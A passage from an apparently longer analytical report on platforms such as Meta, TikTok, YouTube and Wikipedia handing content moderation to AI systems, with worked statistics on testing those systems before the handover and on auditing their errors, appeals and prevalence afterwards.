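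Meta switched moderation models during the rollout, telling staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. A confidence cut-off that works for one model may not work for another, so results from before the switch are weak evidence about what happened after it.

### Bans that nobody would reverse

In July 2026 the *New York Times* described several people who had lost their accounts, and *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells some of their cases. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. The couple appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

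Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. If the hackers posted the material, a system that looked only at the posts could have identified the violation correctly and still punished the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened.

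These cases don't show that the newer systems are worse than the old ones. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. More than 60,000 people signed a petition for explanations and human review of appeals, but a signature doesn't show whether a ban was wrong or which system imposed it.

It is also unclear whether people or software decided the appeals. Constantin describes the refusal the Hansons received as automated. Meta promised in March that people would continue to have a role in appeals against disabled accounts, and Ekonomichna Pravda says that people usually handle users' appeals. Either account could be true of a particular case, since a company can involve people in the process without having them examine every appeal closely.

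The bans expose a weakness in using reinstatements to count mistakes. When Meta rejects a valid appeal, the mistake isn't counted and the case looks like a confirmed violation. If the company trains its models on appeal decisions, the mistake can also enter the training data as a label that seems especially reliable.

### Meta's staff describe the new system

In November 2026, several Meta employees told the *Guardian* anonymously that "skeleton teams" were running the company's moderation. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. Staff said that the AI systems misunderstood context, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake,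 even if they knew somebody at the company.

Accounts of the cuts differ. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff left, while Infobae reports that they have half or a third. Both accounts cover only some teams, so neither gives the total reduction in moderation staff.

Meta replied that its newer systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. It denied that it enforces its rules according to people's politics.

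Both sides may be right. Average results can improve while results in a small language get much worse, and employees who handle complaints will see the failures more often than the successes. According to Infobae, staff also worry that a fast system spreads each flaw to more users. A model that misunderstands an expression, as in the earlier dialect example, can remove every post containing it before anyone notices that the complaints share a cause.

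Dupré also points to violations that Meta left up after users reported them, including AI-generated videos of child abuse. Meta may be removing both too much and too little, since a model can be too strict about one subject and too lax about another.

### Counting incidents

Some coverage of the *Guardian* story cites Repro Uncensored, which monitors digital censorship and recorded 657 incidents between January and June 2026. Infobae says that these occurred across 44 countries and that 514 of them, about 78%, were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 on Meta in all of 2025. Some other reports place all 657 on Meta's platforms.

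In the more detailed breakdown, documented incidents on Meta rose from about 18 a month to 86, nearly a fivefold increase. If all 657 incidents were on Meta, the increase would be more than sixfold. The organisation may have documented more incidents because there were more wrongful bans, because more people knew where to report them, or because it put more effort into documenting them. These causes can reinforce one another after a few well-publicised cases.

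No one can calculate an error rate from the incidents either, because that would require knowing how many decisions Meta made in the same period and which incidents were really mistakes. Five hundred cases are very few on platforms with billions of users, but a single organisation could easily miss thousands more. Infobae cautions that the incidents do not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it.

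The organisation's data on appeals may be more useful. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented response, and it isn't known whether a person wrote those responses. In some of the other cases, the user may have received a reply later or not recorded it. Even so, the figures are better evidence for the complaint that users struggle to get a reply than for any claim about the models' accuracy.

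### TikTok's last few per cent

In the spring of 2026, automated systems were already making 97.4% of TikTok's removals. At that level, a small rise in the automated share can greatly reduce human work. If the share rises from 95% to 97.5% and total removals stay the same, people make half as many removals as before. In July 2026 the company revealed plans to cut 300 jobs, which RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) mentions in its account of platforms replacing moderators with AI.

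The automated share doesn't show how many removals were correct. If TikTok's 2021 error rate of 5% still applied, about 9 million of the 183 million automated removals in the second quarter of 2026 would have been wrong, or around 100,000 a day. Those 9 million would be nearly twice the number of removals people made in that quarter. The true rate may be much lower after five years of better models, but even 1% would mean 1.8 million mistakes. A platform this automated can't rely on its moderators to notice such errors in their ordinary work, because they never see most of the affected videos.

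### Wikipedia lets each community choose

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia, has a tool called Automoderator that undoes edits that are likely to be vandalism. Its model was trained on which past edits volunteers had reverted, so, like the commercial systems, it can learn the volunteers' habits as well as the rules.

Each language edition decides whether to turn Automoderator on. Administrators also choose its level of caution, which determines how high an edit's score must be before the tool undoes it. An edition with many volunteers watching recent changes can set a very high threshold and let the tool handle only obvious vandalism. A small edition, where vandalism might otherwise stay up for days, may accept a few more mistakes. On commercial platforms, the company makes this choice for everyone and seldom publishes the threshold.

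A wrongful revert is also easier to repair than a deleted account. The earlier text remains in the page's history, and another editor can restore it. Because the history is public, outsiders can collect the tool's reverts, see which ones people reversed, and judge a random sample themselves, without needing the foundation's permission or its definition of a mistake.

Open records do not make every error visible. A newcomer whose first edit is wrongly reverted may leave without objecting, and if nobody else looks at the edit, the history will show only an unchallenged revert. Wikipedia's editors also watch one another's work unusually closely. A video platform that published its decisions might attract far fewer volunteers to check them, and it couldn't publish private or illegal material at all.

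### Speed, reversibility and evidence

| | Speed of change | Way back | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2020 | Weeks | Reviewers began returning within months | Quarterly removals, appeals and reinstatements |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Half of human review requests in at most about 18 months | Harder as contracts end and teams shrink | Company averages, staff accounts, individual cases |
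| TikTok | Almost complete for removals by 2026 | Harder with each cut in staff | Quarterly removals and automated share |
| Automoderator | Each community decides | Editors restore the text; the community can switch the tool off | Public history of every revert |

Outsiders can conclude more from YouTube's handover than from any other commercial case, even though it was the fastest, because YouTube published the same counts before, during and after it, with a sharp break between the periods. Meta has changed its rules, models and staffing over an overlapping period, so even a perfectly measured rise in mistakes would be hard to trace to one cause.

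A company can also change its moderation faster than evidence about the change appears. YouTube gives creators 30 days to appeal and counts appeals in the quarter when they arrive, so a mistake made in late June may not show up until the July–September figures. By the time those are published, a company moving as fast as the *Financial Times* describes could have automated several more kinds of decision.

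A company can reverse one wrongful removal in seconds if it still has the content and somebody notices the error, but reversing a whole handover takes people who know the rules, the languages and how users normally talk on the platform. YouTube could bring its reviewers back because it had only sent them home. If Meta ended its contract with the only reviewers who spoke a language and then found a serious problem in that language, it would have to hire and train new ones. Until they were ready, Meta would have to let the system keep deciding the cases or leave them undecided.

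## Testing the system before the handover

A platform should look for serious problems while people still make the decisions, because undoing the handover would require reviewers it may no longer employ.

### Defining the decisions and drawing the cases

The platform first has to state exactly which decisions it would hand over. Testers know which cases to collect if the platform specifies "removing English-language comments under the current bullying rule, except on appeal" rather than just "bullying," which is too vague. A precise definition also keeps anyone from using a good result on spam to argue for automating decisions about threats.

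The choice should rest on tests of current models, because what machines can do changes. *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019), which the British regulator Ofcom commissioned from consultants, concluded that people would have to review highly contextual content for the foreseeable future. Models have improved a great deal since, and a platform can now test them on such content.

The test cases should be a random sample of recent posts, not posts from the review queue. Majumdar and colleagues judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were harmful, compared with only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. A model that removed everything would therefore be right about most of the moderated posts but wrong about nearly all of the random ones.

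A random sample contains few violations, perhaps 40 in 10,000 posts. Testers can find more by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. On the platform with a million posts a day, they might take 1,000 of the 10,000 posts with the highest risk scores and 1,000 of the other 990,000. Each post from the first group then counts as 10 in the results, and each post from the second as 990.

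*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version of this sampling at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. A post's chance of being picked depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the resulting samples was 6 to 11 times that in samples picked by views alone. Low-scoring posts must keep some chance of selection, or the test will never include something like the coded phrase that scored 0.05. But one violation among them would count as 990 violations, so the estimate of missed violations can vary a lot from sample to sample.

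### Reference labels in practice

Next, experts decide what the right answer was in each case. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the "golden set" that Pinterest keeps for this purpose. Highly trained specialists label the items, and the company scores its ordinary reviewers and its language models against those labels. To extend the set, a program looks for content unlike anything already in it and sends that content to the specialists.

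Each label applies to a fixed version of the rule. When the rule changes, the specialists relabel the set, and the company can see which items' labels have changed before it retrains a reviewer or rewrites a prompt.

The experts should see neither the reviewer's verdict nor the system's, because people readily adopt a suggested answer. Ideally, they should also judge each case separately before discussing it. Tian and colleagues measure both how often labellers are right and how much more often they agree than chance would produce. Labellers who agree with each other but not with the golden set probably misunderstand the rule in the same way, and they need different training from labellers who each make their own mistakes. If the experts still disagree, the case is disputed, and the testers should report it separately instead of marking one side wrong.

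Small changes in how people label content can affect test results more than the difference being measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.06–0.07% of Instagram views in one quarter and 0.09–0.11% in the next. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. If a platform tested its reviewers before such a change and its system afterwards, it would be judging them by different standards.

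### Scoring people and the system on the same cases

The reviewers and the system should judge the same posts, and the reference labels must come from other people. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) likewise keeps separate labels for scoring and for comparison. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, make independent mistakes, and set the reference label by majority vote. Each reviewer will match the majority 84% of the time, because their own vote counts toward it. A system that is also right 80% of the time will match it only 74% of the time, so it will look ten points worse than the reviewers even though it is equally accurate.

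Pinterest's results on adult content show how much a test result depends on the measure and on which human reviewers the system is compared with. The figures are differences, in percentage points, from the results of a single non-expert reviewer.

| | Violations found | Harmless items flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +0.9 |
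| GPT-5, prompt that limits false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 | −5.8 |

With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 was more accurate than one reviewer and less accurate than three. Tian and colleagues suggest basing the pass mark instead on the share of violations found minus the share of harmless items flagged. On that measure, GPT-5 scored three points lower than the single reviewer. A company that chose its measure after seeing these results could have reported that GPT-5 did better or worse than a single reviewer, so companies should write down the measure and the pass mark before the test.

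About half the items in this golden set are violations, so false alarms and misses count about equally. On ordinary traffic, where most posts are harmless, flagging another 16.5% of harmless posts would be disastrous. The real increase would probably be smaller, since the set deliberately includes difficult cases, but a platform would need the random sample to measure it.

Passing a test on one rule is weak evidence that a system will apply another rule well. In later tests by Dobi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer violations than a single reviewer in one policy area and only 4 points fewer in another. In the first area, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more than the reviewer. Dobi and colleagues insist on repeating the test whenever a platform changes models, and the 18-point gap between these two leading models is a good reason to do so.

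### Why agreement with past reviewers isn't enough

Measuring how often the system matches decisions already in the log is much cheaper than using experts, but it can't show that the system is better than the reviewers who made those decisions. The reviewers score 100% by definition, and the system loses points for every mistake of theirs it corrects, as in the earlier example of the dialect posts.

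There is a partial way round this when several people have labelled each post independently. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that under certain assumptions the average annotator can't be more accurate than

√(average agreement between annotators)

where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If five annotators agree with one another 75% of the time, the average is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.75) / 25 = 0.8, and the ceiling is 89.4%. Agreement with the majority vote, meanwhile, sets a floor under the model's accuracy. A model that matched the majority on 92% of 10,000 posts would therefore beat the average annotator, with about 96% confidence by the simpler of their two methods.

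The proof assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. When the choice is between removing and keeping a post, the model would have to be right on more than half of the posts that the majority gets wrong. A model trained on the reviewers' decisions would probably fail that condition wherever the reviewers share a mistake. In those cases, only experts who understand the posts can tell whether the model is improving on the reviewers or imitating them.

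### How many cases a test needs

A small advantage takes a large test to detect. The usual formula for the number of decisions from each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If people are wrong 10% of the time and the system makes 13% fewer mistakes, its error rate is 8.7%, and n is about 7,900. The platform needs that many decisions from people and that many from the system for every combination of language and rule it wants to judge separately. With 20 languages and 10 rules, that is nearly 1.6 million decisions from each.

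The formula assumes that people and the system judge different posts. If they judge the same posts, experts can compare them by labeling only the posts on which they disagree. When they agree on whether to remove a post, both are right or both are wrong, so that post can't show which is better. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 17% of posts, and experts would need to label only some 1,300 of the 7,900. Experts should still label a sample of the posts on which they agree, because that is the only way to find mistakes that both make.

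Errors in the reference labels further increase the number of decisions needed. If the experts are wrong at random on 5% of cases, the measured error rates become 14.0% and 12.8%, the gap narrows, and a test with separate groups needs about 13,300 decisions in each group.

Missed violations are the hardest to test because all 7,900 cases have to be violations. At 40 violations per 10,000 posts, a purely random sample would need about 2 million posts. A language with 1,000 posts a day would produce four violations daily, so collecting 7,900 would take more than five years.

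A platform can't show a 13% improvement in such a small language, so it should test whether the system is much worse than people. Telling an error rate of 10% from one of 20% takes only about 200 violations, or seven weeks of posts. The platform should decide in advance how much worse it would accept.

### Shadow tests

A shadow test follows the test on past cases. The system evaluates live posts and records what it would have done, while people continue to make the actual decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers software that controls networks and other critical systems, places this stage after offline tests and before any limited live use.

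Some evidence from other fields suggests that the extra stage of shadow testing is worth having. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for robots and similar agents. Of the faults found before activation, 60% were found by testing the upgrade in isolation and the other 40% by running it in shadow mode alongside the old version. Some faults depended on live timing and never appeared in isolation.

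A reviewer who judges a reported comment the next day can read the replies, in which the supposed victim may be laughing, but a system that acts within seconds has to decide without them. A test on past cases may give the system the whole conversation and so overstate how well it will do. Live posts also come with missing thumbnails, unfinished transcripts and languages that the test left out.

Reviewers shouldn't see the system's decisions during the shadow test, or their own decisions will no longer be independent of the system's. Experts then judge a sample of the posts.

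Nobody appeals against the system's decisions or changes their wording to evade them, because the decisions have no effect. The platform can learn how users respond only by letting the system act.

### Handing over a small share, then more

A platform might start by letting the system moderate 1% of accounts, chosen at random, and compare them with similar accounts that people still moderate. Choosing accounts instead of single posts keeps each user under the same moderation process throughout the test, including for appeals.

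*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports a live comparison on a video platform, covering 12 types of problem. On average, the new system acted on 41% more content, and precision improved by 19%. The extra actions could have been mostly removals of harmless videos, but the improved precision means that a larger share of the system's actions were correct. Neither figure measures how many violations it missed.

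A trial on a small share of accounts can detect large failures but not small differences. If the platform removes 4,000 posts a day, 1% of its accounts will produce about 40 removals a day. Detecting a rise in the share of wrongful removals from 9% to 18% takes about 220 removals in each group, or five to six days. Detecting a change of one percentage point would take ten months or more, so evidence of a modest improvement has to come from the larger test on past cases.

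The platform then gradually increases the share of cases the system handles. Before each step, it writes down what would make it stop or go back. The thresholds below are invented.

| System decides for | Go back if |
|---|---|
| 1% of accounts | The share of wrongful removals is double that in the human group |
| 10% of accounts | Successful appeals per 1,000 removals rise by half, or appeals wait more than three days |
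| 50% of accounts | Experts find a clearly higher error rate than people's in any language or under any rule |

Without written conditions for the handover, a manager who has already promised savings will be tempted to explain away each bad result. Someone who isn't responsible for the savings should have the power to stop the rollout.

Returning to the old method also takes technical preparation. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes how engineers automated the choice between outside service providers. They first switched the system on for one operation in one region, and they documented an emergency stop, traffic limits and a procedure for returning to the old method. A moderation system could similarly pause for human review when its removals exceed an hourly limit. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief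 period in late 2025. An hourly limit might contain such an error before anyone understood the cause.

Switching the system off doesn't restore the posts it has already removed, so the platform has to keep their content and record which version of the model made each decision. The platform also needs enough reviewers to take the work back, which it can test by giving them the system's cases for a day before it cuts any jobs.

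### Meta's standard

Meta says it will not move to AI-first enforcement, in which the system decides most cases and people handle the exceptions, until the new technology has consistently beaten its existing systems "in all of our tests". It compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks, which it hasn't published. It plans to make the change in phases.

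Taken literally, "all of our tests" is a very hard standard to meet. If a system really is better and each of 20 independent tests has an 80% chance of showing it, the chance of passing all 20 is about 1%. Meta must therefore be running very large tests, running few of them, or counting any lead, however small, as a pass. Meeting the standard also means much less if the company can revise a failed test and run it again.

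The role of the experienced reviewers is also unclear. If their decisions serve as the reference labels, the system can't score higher than they do, but it can score higher than ordinary reviewers judged against the same labels. If the system is being compared with the experienced reviewers, someone else has to supply the right answers. Meta's "current methods" are a mixture of older software and people, so a system can do better than them without doing better than Meta's best reviewers.

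### Meta's figures

Meta says that in early tests its systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If both judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, which is possible if the solicitation was well disguised. But the system may have searched many posts that no reviewer opened, and then the result would reflect wider coverage more than better judgment. Wider coverage is valuable, but it doesn't show that the system should take over decisions on the posts people do review.

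Meta claims that its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. This claim has the same weakness, and Meta also gives no error rate.

The later figures are more modest and more believable. According to the statement Dupré quotes, the systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The effect on users depends on whether "13% fewer" refers to the number of mistakes or to their rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of removals on Facebook were correct. If that held for human reviewers, 1,000 of their removals would include 910 real violations and 90 mistakes. A system that finds 10% more violations would remove 1,001 violations, and it would make 78 mistakes if the number of mistakes fell by 13%, or 85 if the rate did.

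A reader would need several more facts to judge either set of figures:

| Missing fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Reference labels | Agreement with past reviewers would reward the system for copying their mistakes |
| Case mix | A lead on spam could outweigh a loss on bullying |
| Languages | A few large ones can determine the average |
| Severity | One missed threat may do more harm than many missed insults |
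| Intervals | With 2,000 decisions per side and a human error rate of 10%, "13% fewer" could be anything from 5% more to 31% fewer |
| Comparison reviewers | A lead over one hurried contractor could be a loss to three specialists |

The last point is a real possibility at Meta, which Bloomberg notes has paid outside contractors to moderate content. The company also switched models during the rollout, and the statement Dupré quotes doesn't specify which model was tested.

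The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have asked the company to publish its test results. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues want the results to cover the models' performance across different cultures and in conflict zones, which an overall average doesn't show.

### What a better average can hide

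The system can make fewer mistakes than people overall but more in some languages. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of decisions in every language, while the system is wrong on 8% of 90,000 decisions in widely spoken languages and 15% of 10,000 decisions in less common ones. The system makes 7,200 + 1,500 = 8,700 mistakes, compared with 10,000 for people. The company can truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes, although speakers of the less common languages face 50% more.

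The platform should therefore set a pass mark for each group and hand over decisions only in the groups where the system meets it. In this example, it could automate the large languages and keep people on the small ones, which would lower the error rate to 8.2%, compared with automating everything.

Testing many groups separately creates false alarms. If the system were exactly as good as people in all 200 combinations of language and rule, it would still look significantly worse in about five of them by chance. The remedy is to retest those groups on new cases rather than dismiss every bad result as a fluke, since some may be real.

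### Testing the whole arrangement

Testing the model alone can't show how many mistakes will reach users, because that also depends on how reviewers handle the escalated posts. On the platform with a million posts a day, the same model leads to 8,750 mistakes daily if reviewers judge those posts for themselves, but 14,250 if they accept the model's decision without thinking half the time.

Appeals can even reverse the result of a comparison between people and the system. Suppose that people wrongly remove 360 posts a day and appeals restore a quarter of them, leaving 270 down. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly removes 313. If the company has also cut the appeals team, so that appeals restore only 5% of these posts, 297 stay down. More harmless posts are then lost for good, even though the initial decisions have improved. A similar effect could reconcile Meta's test results with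 its employees' complaint that mistakes have become harder to fix.

The live trial should use the staffing, time limits and appeals process that the platform intends to keep. If the best reviewers handle the escalated cases during the trial and then leave, the trial will have tested an arrangement that no longer exists. Even a realistic trial will probably be too short to show whether reviewers gradually lose their sense of what ordinary posts look like, which is one reason to keep measuring after launch.

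### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and the people deciding cases in the meantime also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 10% of a million decisions a day and the system would be wrong on 8.7%, each month of delay causes 390,000 avoidable mistakes. Reviewers also keep seeing material that a machine could have handled. Aswad and colleagues, though wary of the change, accept that better systems could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected.

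Meta's results are an example of what a company might lose by delaying. The share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Other changes may have contributed, since there was no comparison group. Still, a company that had waited another year might have missed much of that improvement.

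This is a good argument against holding the system to a standard that the reviewers themselves don't meet. It is a weaker argument against testing, because delay does harm only if the system is better, and large improvements are quick to confirm. Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 decisions each from the system and the reviewers, which a busy platform can collect in a day and experts can label within weeks. Small differences take longer to confirm, but waiting then does less harm per decision. A platform can also hand over the rules and languages that pass early while it keeps testing the rest.

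The case for a quick handover is strongest where human review hardly exists, such as in a language with no regular reviewer, because even a mediocre system may be an improvement there. But the platform will struggle to find experts to supply reference labels in that language. It could hire a few speakers for a short test, which costs far less than a permanent team, and begin with actions that are easy to reverse, such as showing a post to fewer people until someone who understands it has reviewed it.

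## Measuring errors after the handover

After the handover, a platform still learns of some of the system's mistakes when reviewers correct its judgments of escalated posts, users report violations and people appeal against removals. None of these sources provides a representative sample of the system's decisions. To estimate the overall error rate, the platform has to have experts re-judge a random sample of all decisions, including ones the system made with high confidence.

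### Why the review queue and user reports mislead

On the platform with a million posts a day, the model would be wrong about 30% of the posts it escalates. A manager who applied that rate to the 950,000 posts the system decides alone would expect 285,000 errors a day, but the actual number would be 4,750. The queue can also lead managers to underestimate errors. If retraining makes the model confidently wrong about a kind of post it used to escalate, those posts leave the queue. Reviewers then correct fewer mistakes, so the system seems to have improved.

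User reports reveal missed violations only when someone minds enough to complain. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the share of views that go to violating content correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

Platforms often publish the share of removed content that their systems found before any user reported it. This share doesn't measure missed violations, because it leaves out every violation that the system passed and nobody reported. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) put the figure at over 97% and acknowledged that it doesn't show what the company is missing. TikTok's figure of 99.5% has the same limitation.

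### What moves the overturn rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. It depends on how many mistakes the system makes, but also on who appeals, how hard it is to appeal and who decides the appeals. In every row of the invented example below, 1,000 of 10,000 removals were wrong.

| Appeals process | Appeals against wrongful removals | Appeals against correct removals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
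|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short form, careful human review | 100 | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| One click, careful human review | 200 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| Long form, careful human review | 80 | 45 | 80 | 64% |
| Short form, same model decides and repeats 90% of its mistakes | 100 | 180 | 10 | 4% |

In *AppealMod* (2023), Atreja, Im and colleagues tested a harder appeal process on r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members. During four months in 2022, 880 banned users appealed. About half, chosen at random, followed Reddit's usual process. The others had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules before a moderator saw their appeal. Most of those who finished the form took about five minutes or less.

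Moderators granted 48 of the 438 ordinary appeals, or 11%. Of the 442 people who got the form, only 131 completed it, and moderators granted 42 of their appeals, or 32%. The form was assigned at random, so the bans were presumably about equally sound in both groups. The share of appeals granted nearly tripled because people with weak cases gave up. The difference between 48 and 42 may well be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out that the form also put off some people with good cases.

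How well appeals measure errors also depends on how independent the second decision is. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *User Appeals*, companies usually handle appeals with the same tools and structures as the original review, and some copy that review as closely as possible. This consistency is useful because a platform that judged appeals by a different standard might repeatedly lift and reimpose the same penalty. But reviewers who have only the information the system used will tend to miss the same context. If the same model also decides the appeal, a low overturn rate mainly measures its consistency rather than its accuracy.

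Outsiders can't always tell whether a person or software decided an appeal. YouTube states that a person reviews every appeal against a content decision, but creators quoted in PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* received rejections within minutes in November 2025. A person can reject an obvious case that quickly, so the timing doesn't prove that software decided. YouTube could settle the question by logging who opened each appeal and for how long.

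The share of decisions reversed changes again when someone outside the company reviews them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed internally. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Only the few most persistent users took their cases to these bodies, so the 52% doesn't apply to appeals in general. At one such body, more than three-quarters of decisions went against the platform, but some did so only because the platform never sent the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

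### What appeals can prove

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a successful appeal is a removal the platform itself admits was wrong. There are therefore at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals, no matter who chose to appeal.

Suppose a platform sets a limit of 3% wrongful removals, removes a million posts, and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform can tell without an audit that it missed its target. It would have known this once reversals passed 30,000, with more than a third still to come. Some reversals may have been goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence, but the platform still missed its target unless these make up more than 36% of the total.

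Confirmed user reports similarly set a minimum for missed violations. If the system removes a million posts and misses another 140,000 that the platform takes down after a report, the system found at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 88%. This limit holds only if the million includes every violation of that kind that the platform removed without a report.

Neither calculation can show that a platform has met its target. Agarwal and colleagues present only the theory, without data from Meta. A company that grants fewer appeals lowers the minimum without correcting any mistakes. If it allows appeals against only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3% limit, however bad the system is.

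The reversals must also come from the same set of removals they are compared with. A count of reversals in March includes some posts removed in February and leaves out posts removed in March but restored in April. Meta restores content both after appeals and when it finds its own mistakes, so its total of restored posts isn't a count of successful appeals.

### A random audit sample

Suppose the platform's experts can judge 4,000 of one day's 950,000 automated decisions. As in the tests before the handover, the platform samples the riskier ones more heavily. It draws 2,000 at random from 900,000 low-risk decisions and another 2,000 from 50,000 riskier ones. Every error the experts find counts as one divided by its chance of being in the sample:

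estimated errors = Σ 1 / (chance of being sampled)

A low-risk decision had a 2,000 in 900,000 chance of being sampled, so each error found in that group represents 450 errors. Each error found in the riskier group represents 25.

| | Decisions | Sampled | Errors found | Each counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 900,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 450 | 2,250 |
| Riskier | 50,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
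| Total | 950,000 | 4,000 | 105 | | 4,750 |

The estimated error rate is 0.5% (4,750 out of 950,000). The raw rate in the sample, 2.6% (105 out of 4,000), is about five times too high because half of the sample came from the riskier group.

The 95% margin of error depends on the size of each group (N), its sample size (n) and the error rate found there (p):

margin = 1.96 × √(Σ N² × p(1 − p) / n)

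This gives a margin of about 2,000, so the true number of errors is probably between 2,700 and 6,800. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where each error found in the sample adds 450 to the estimate. Moving 1,200 reviews from the riskier group to the low-risk one would reduce the margin to about 1,700 without increasing the total number of reviews. The formula is also rough because reviewers found only five errors in the low-risk sample. A more exact method gives a range of about 730 to 5,250 for the low-risk errors alone.

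A sample can contain no errors even when the system makes some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a sample of 2,000 contains no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, or about 1,350 errors among the 900,000 low-risk decisions.

Removals need their own sample. If the system removes 4,000 posts a day out of a million decisions, a random sample of 2,000 decisions would include about eight removals, too few to judge how many are wrong. Meta samples removals separately, according to its *Precision* (2025). Sometimes two people label a sampled post, and a third decides if they disagree.

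Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. It also reported that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content produced. The second figure looks far better mainly because it counts all posts, most of which are never removed. Neither figure includes missed violations, which only a sample of the posts left up can reveal.

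The platform should save a copy of each sampled post when the system makes its decision. If writers delete abusive posts before the auditors review them, the remaining sample will contain too little abuse. Auditors must also understand what they read. The coded phrase that scored 0.05 appeared in about 1,400 posts a day, so the low-risk sample would contain about three of them, two abusive. These could be two of the five errors in the example. An auditor who didn't know the code would pass both, and the estimate would fall by 900.

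### How much violating content people see

An audit that counts every post equally gives a missed threat with a million views the same weight as an insult that nobody read. Prevalence corrects for this by measuring the share of views that go to violating content:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views

Meta estimates how often users see violating content by drawing a random sample of views and having people label what each one showed. It samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and publishes a 95% range. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, it gives only an upper limit, for much the same reason that finding no violations in a sample of n views still allows a rate as high as about 3/n. The estimate excludes private messages.

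YouTube's equivalent, the Violative View Rate, excludes spam. According to Google, it fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

During YouTube's handover in 2020, removals nearly doubled between the first and second quarters, but the share of views that went to violations barely changed, from 0.17–0.20% to 0.18–0.21%. The extra removals may have kept the share from rising while reviewers were away. But two-thirds of the videos removed that spring had ten views or fewer, so removing them could hardly have affected the share.

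Prevalence doesn't measure wrongful removals, so a platform could score very well on it by deleting everything doubtful. It can also change when the moderation system stays the same. Google reports that YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its rules on online gambling. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

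Pinterest measures prevalence every day, with a language model as the labeller. Dobi and colleagues explain how the model's mistakes distort the result:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

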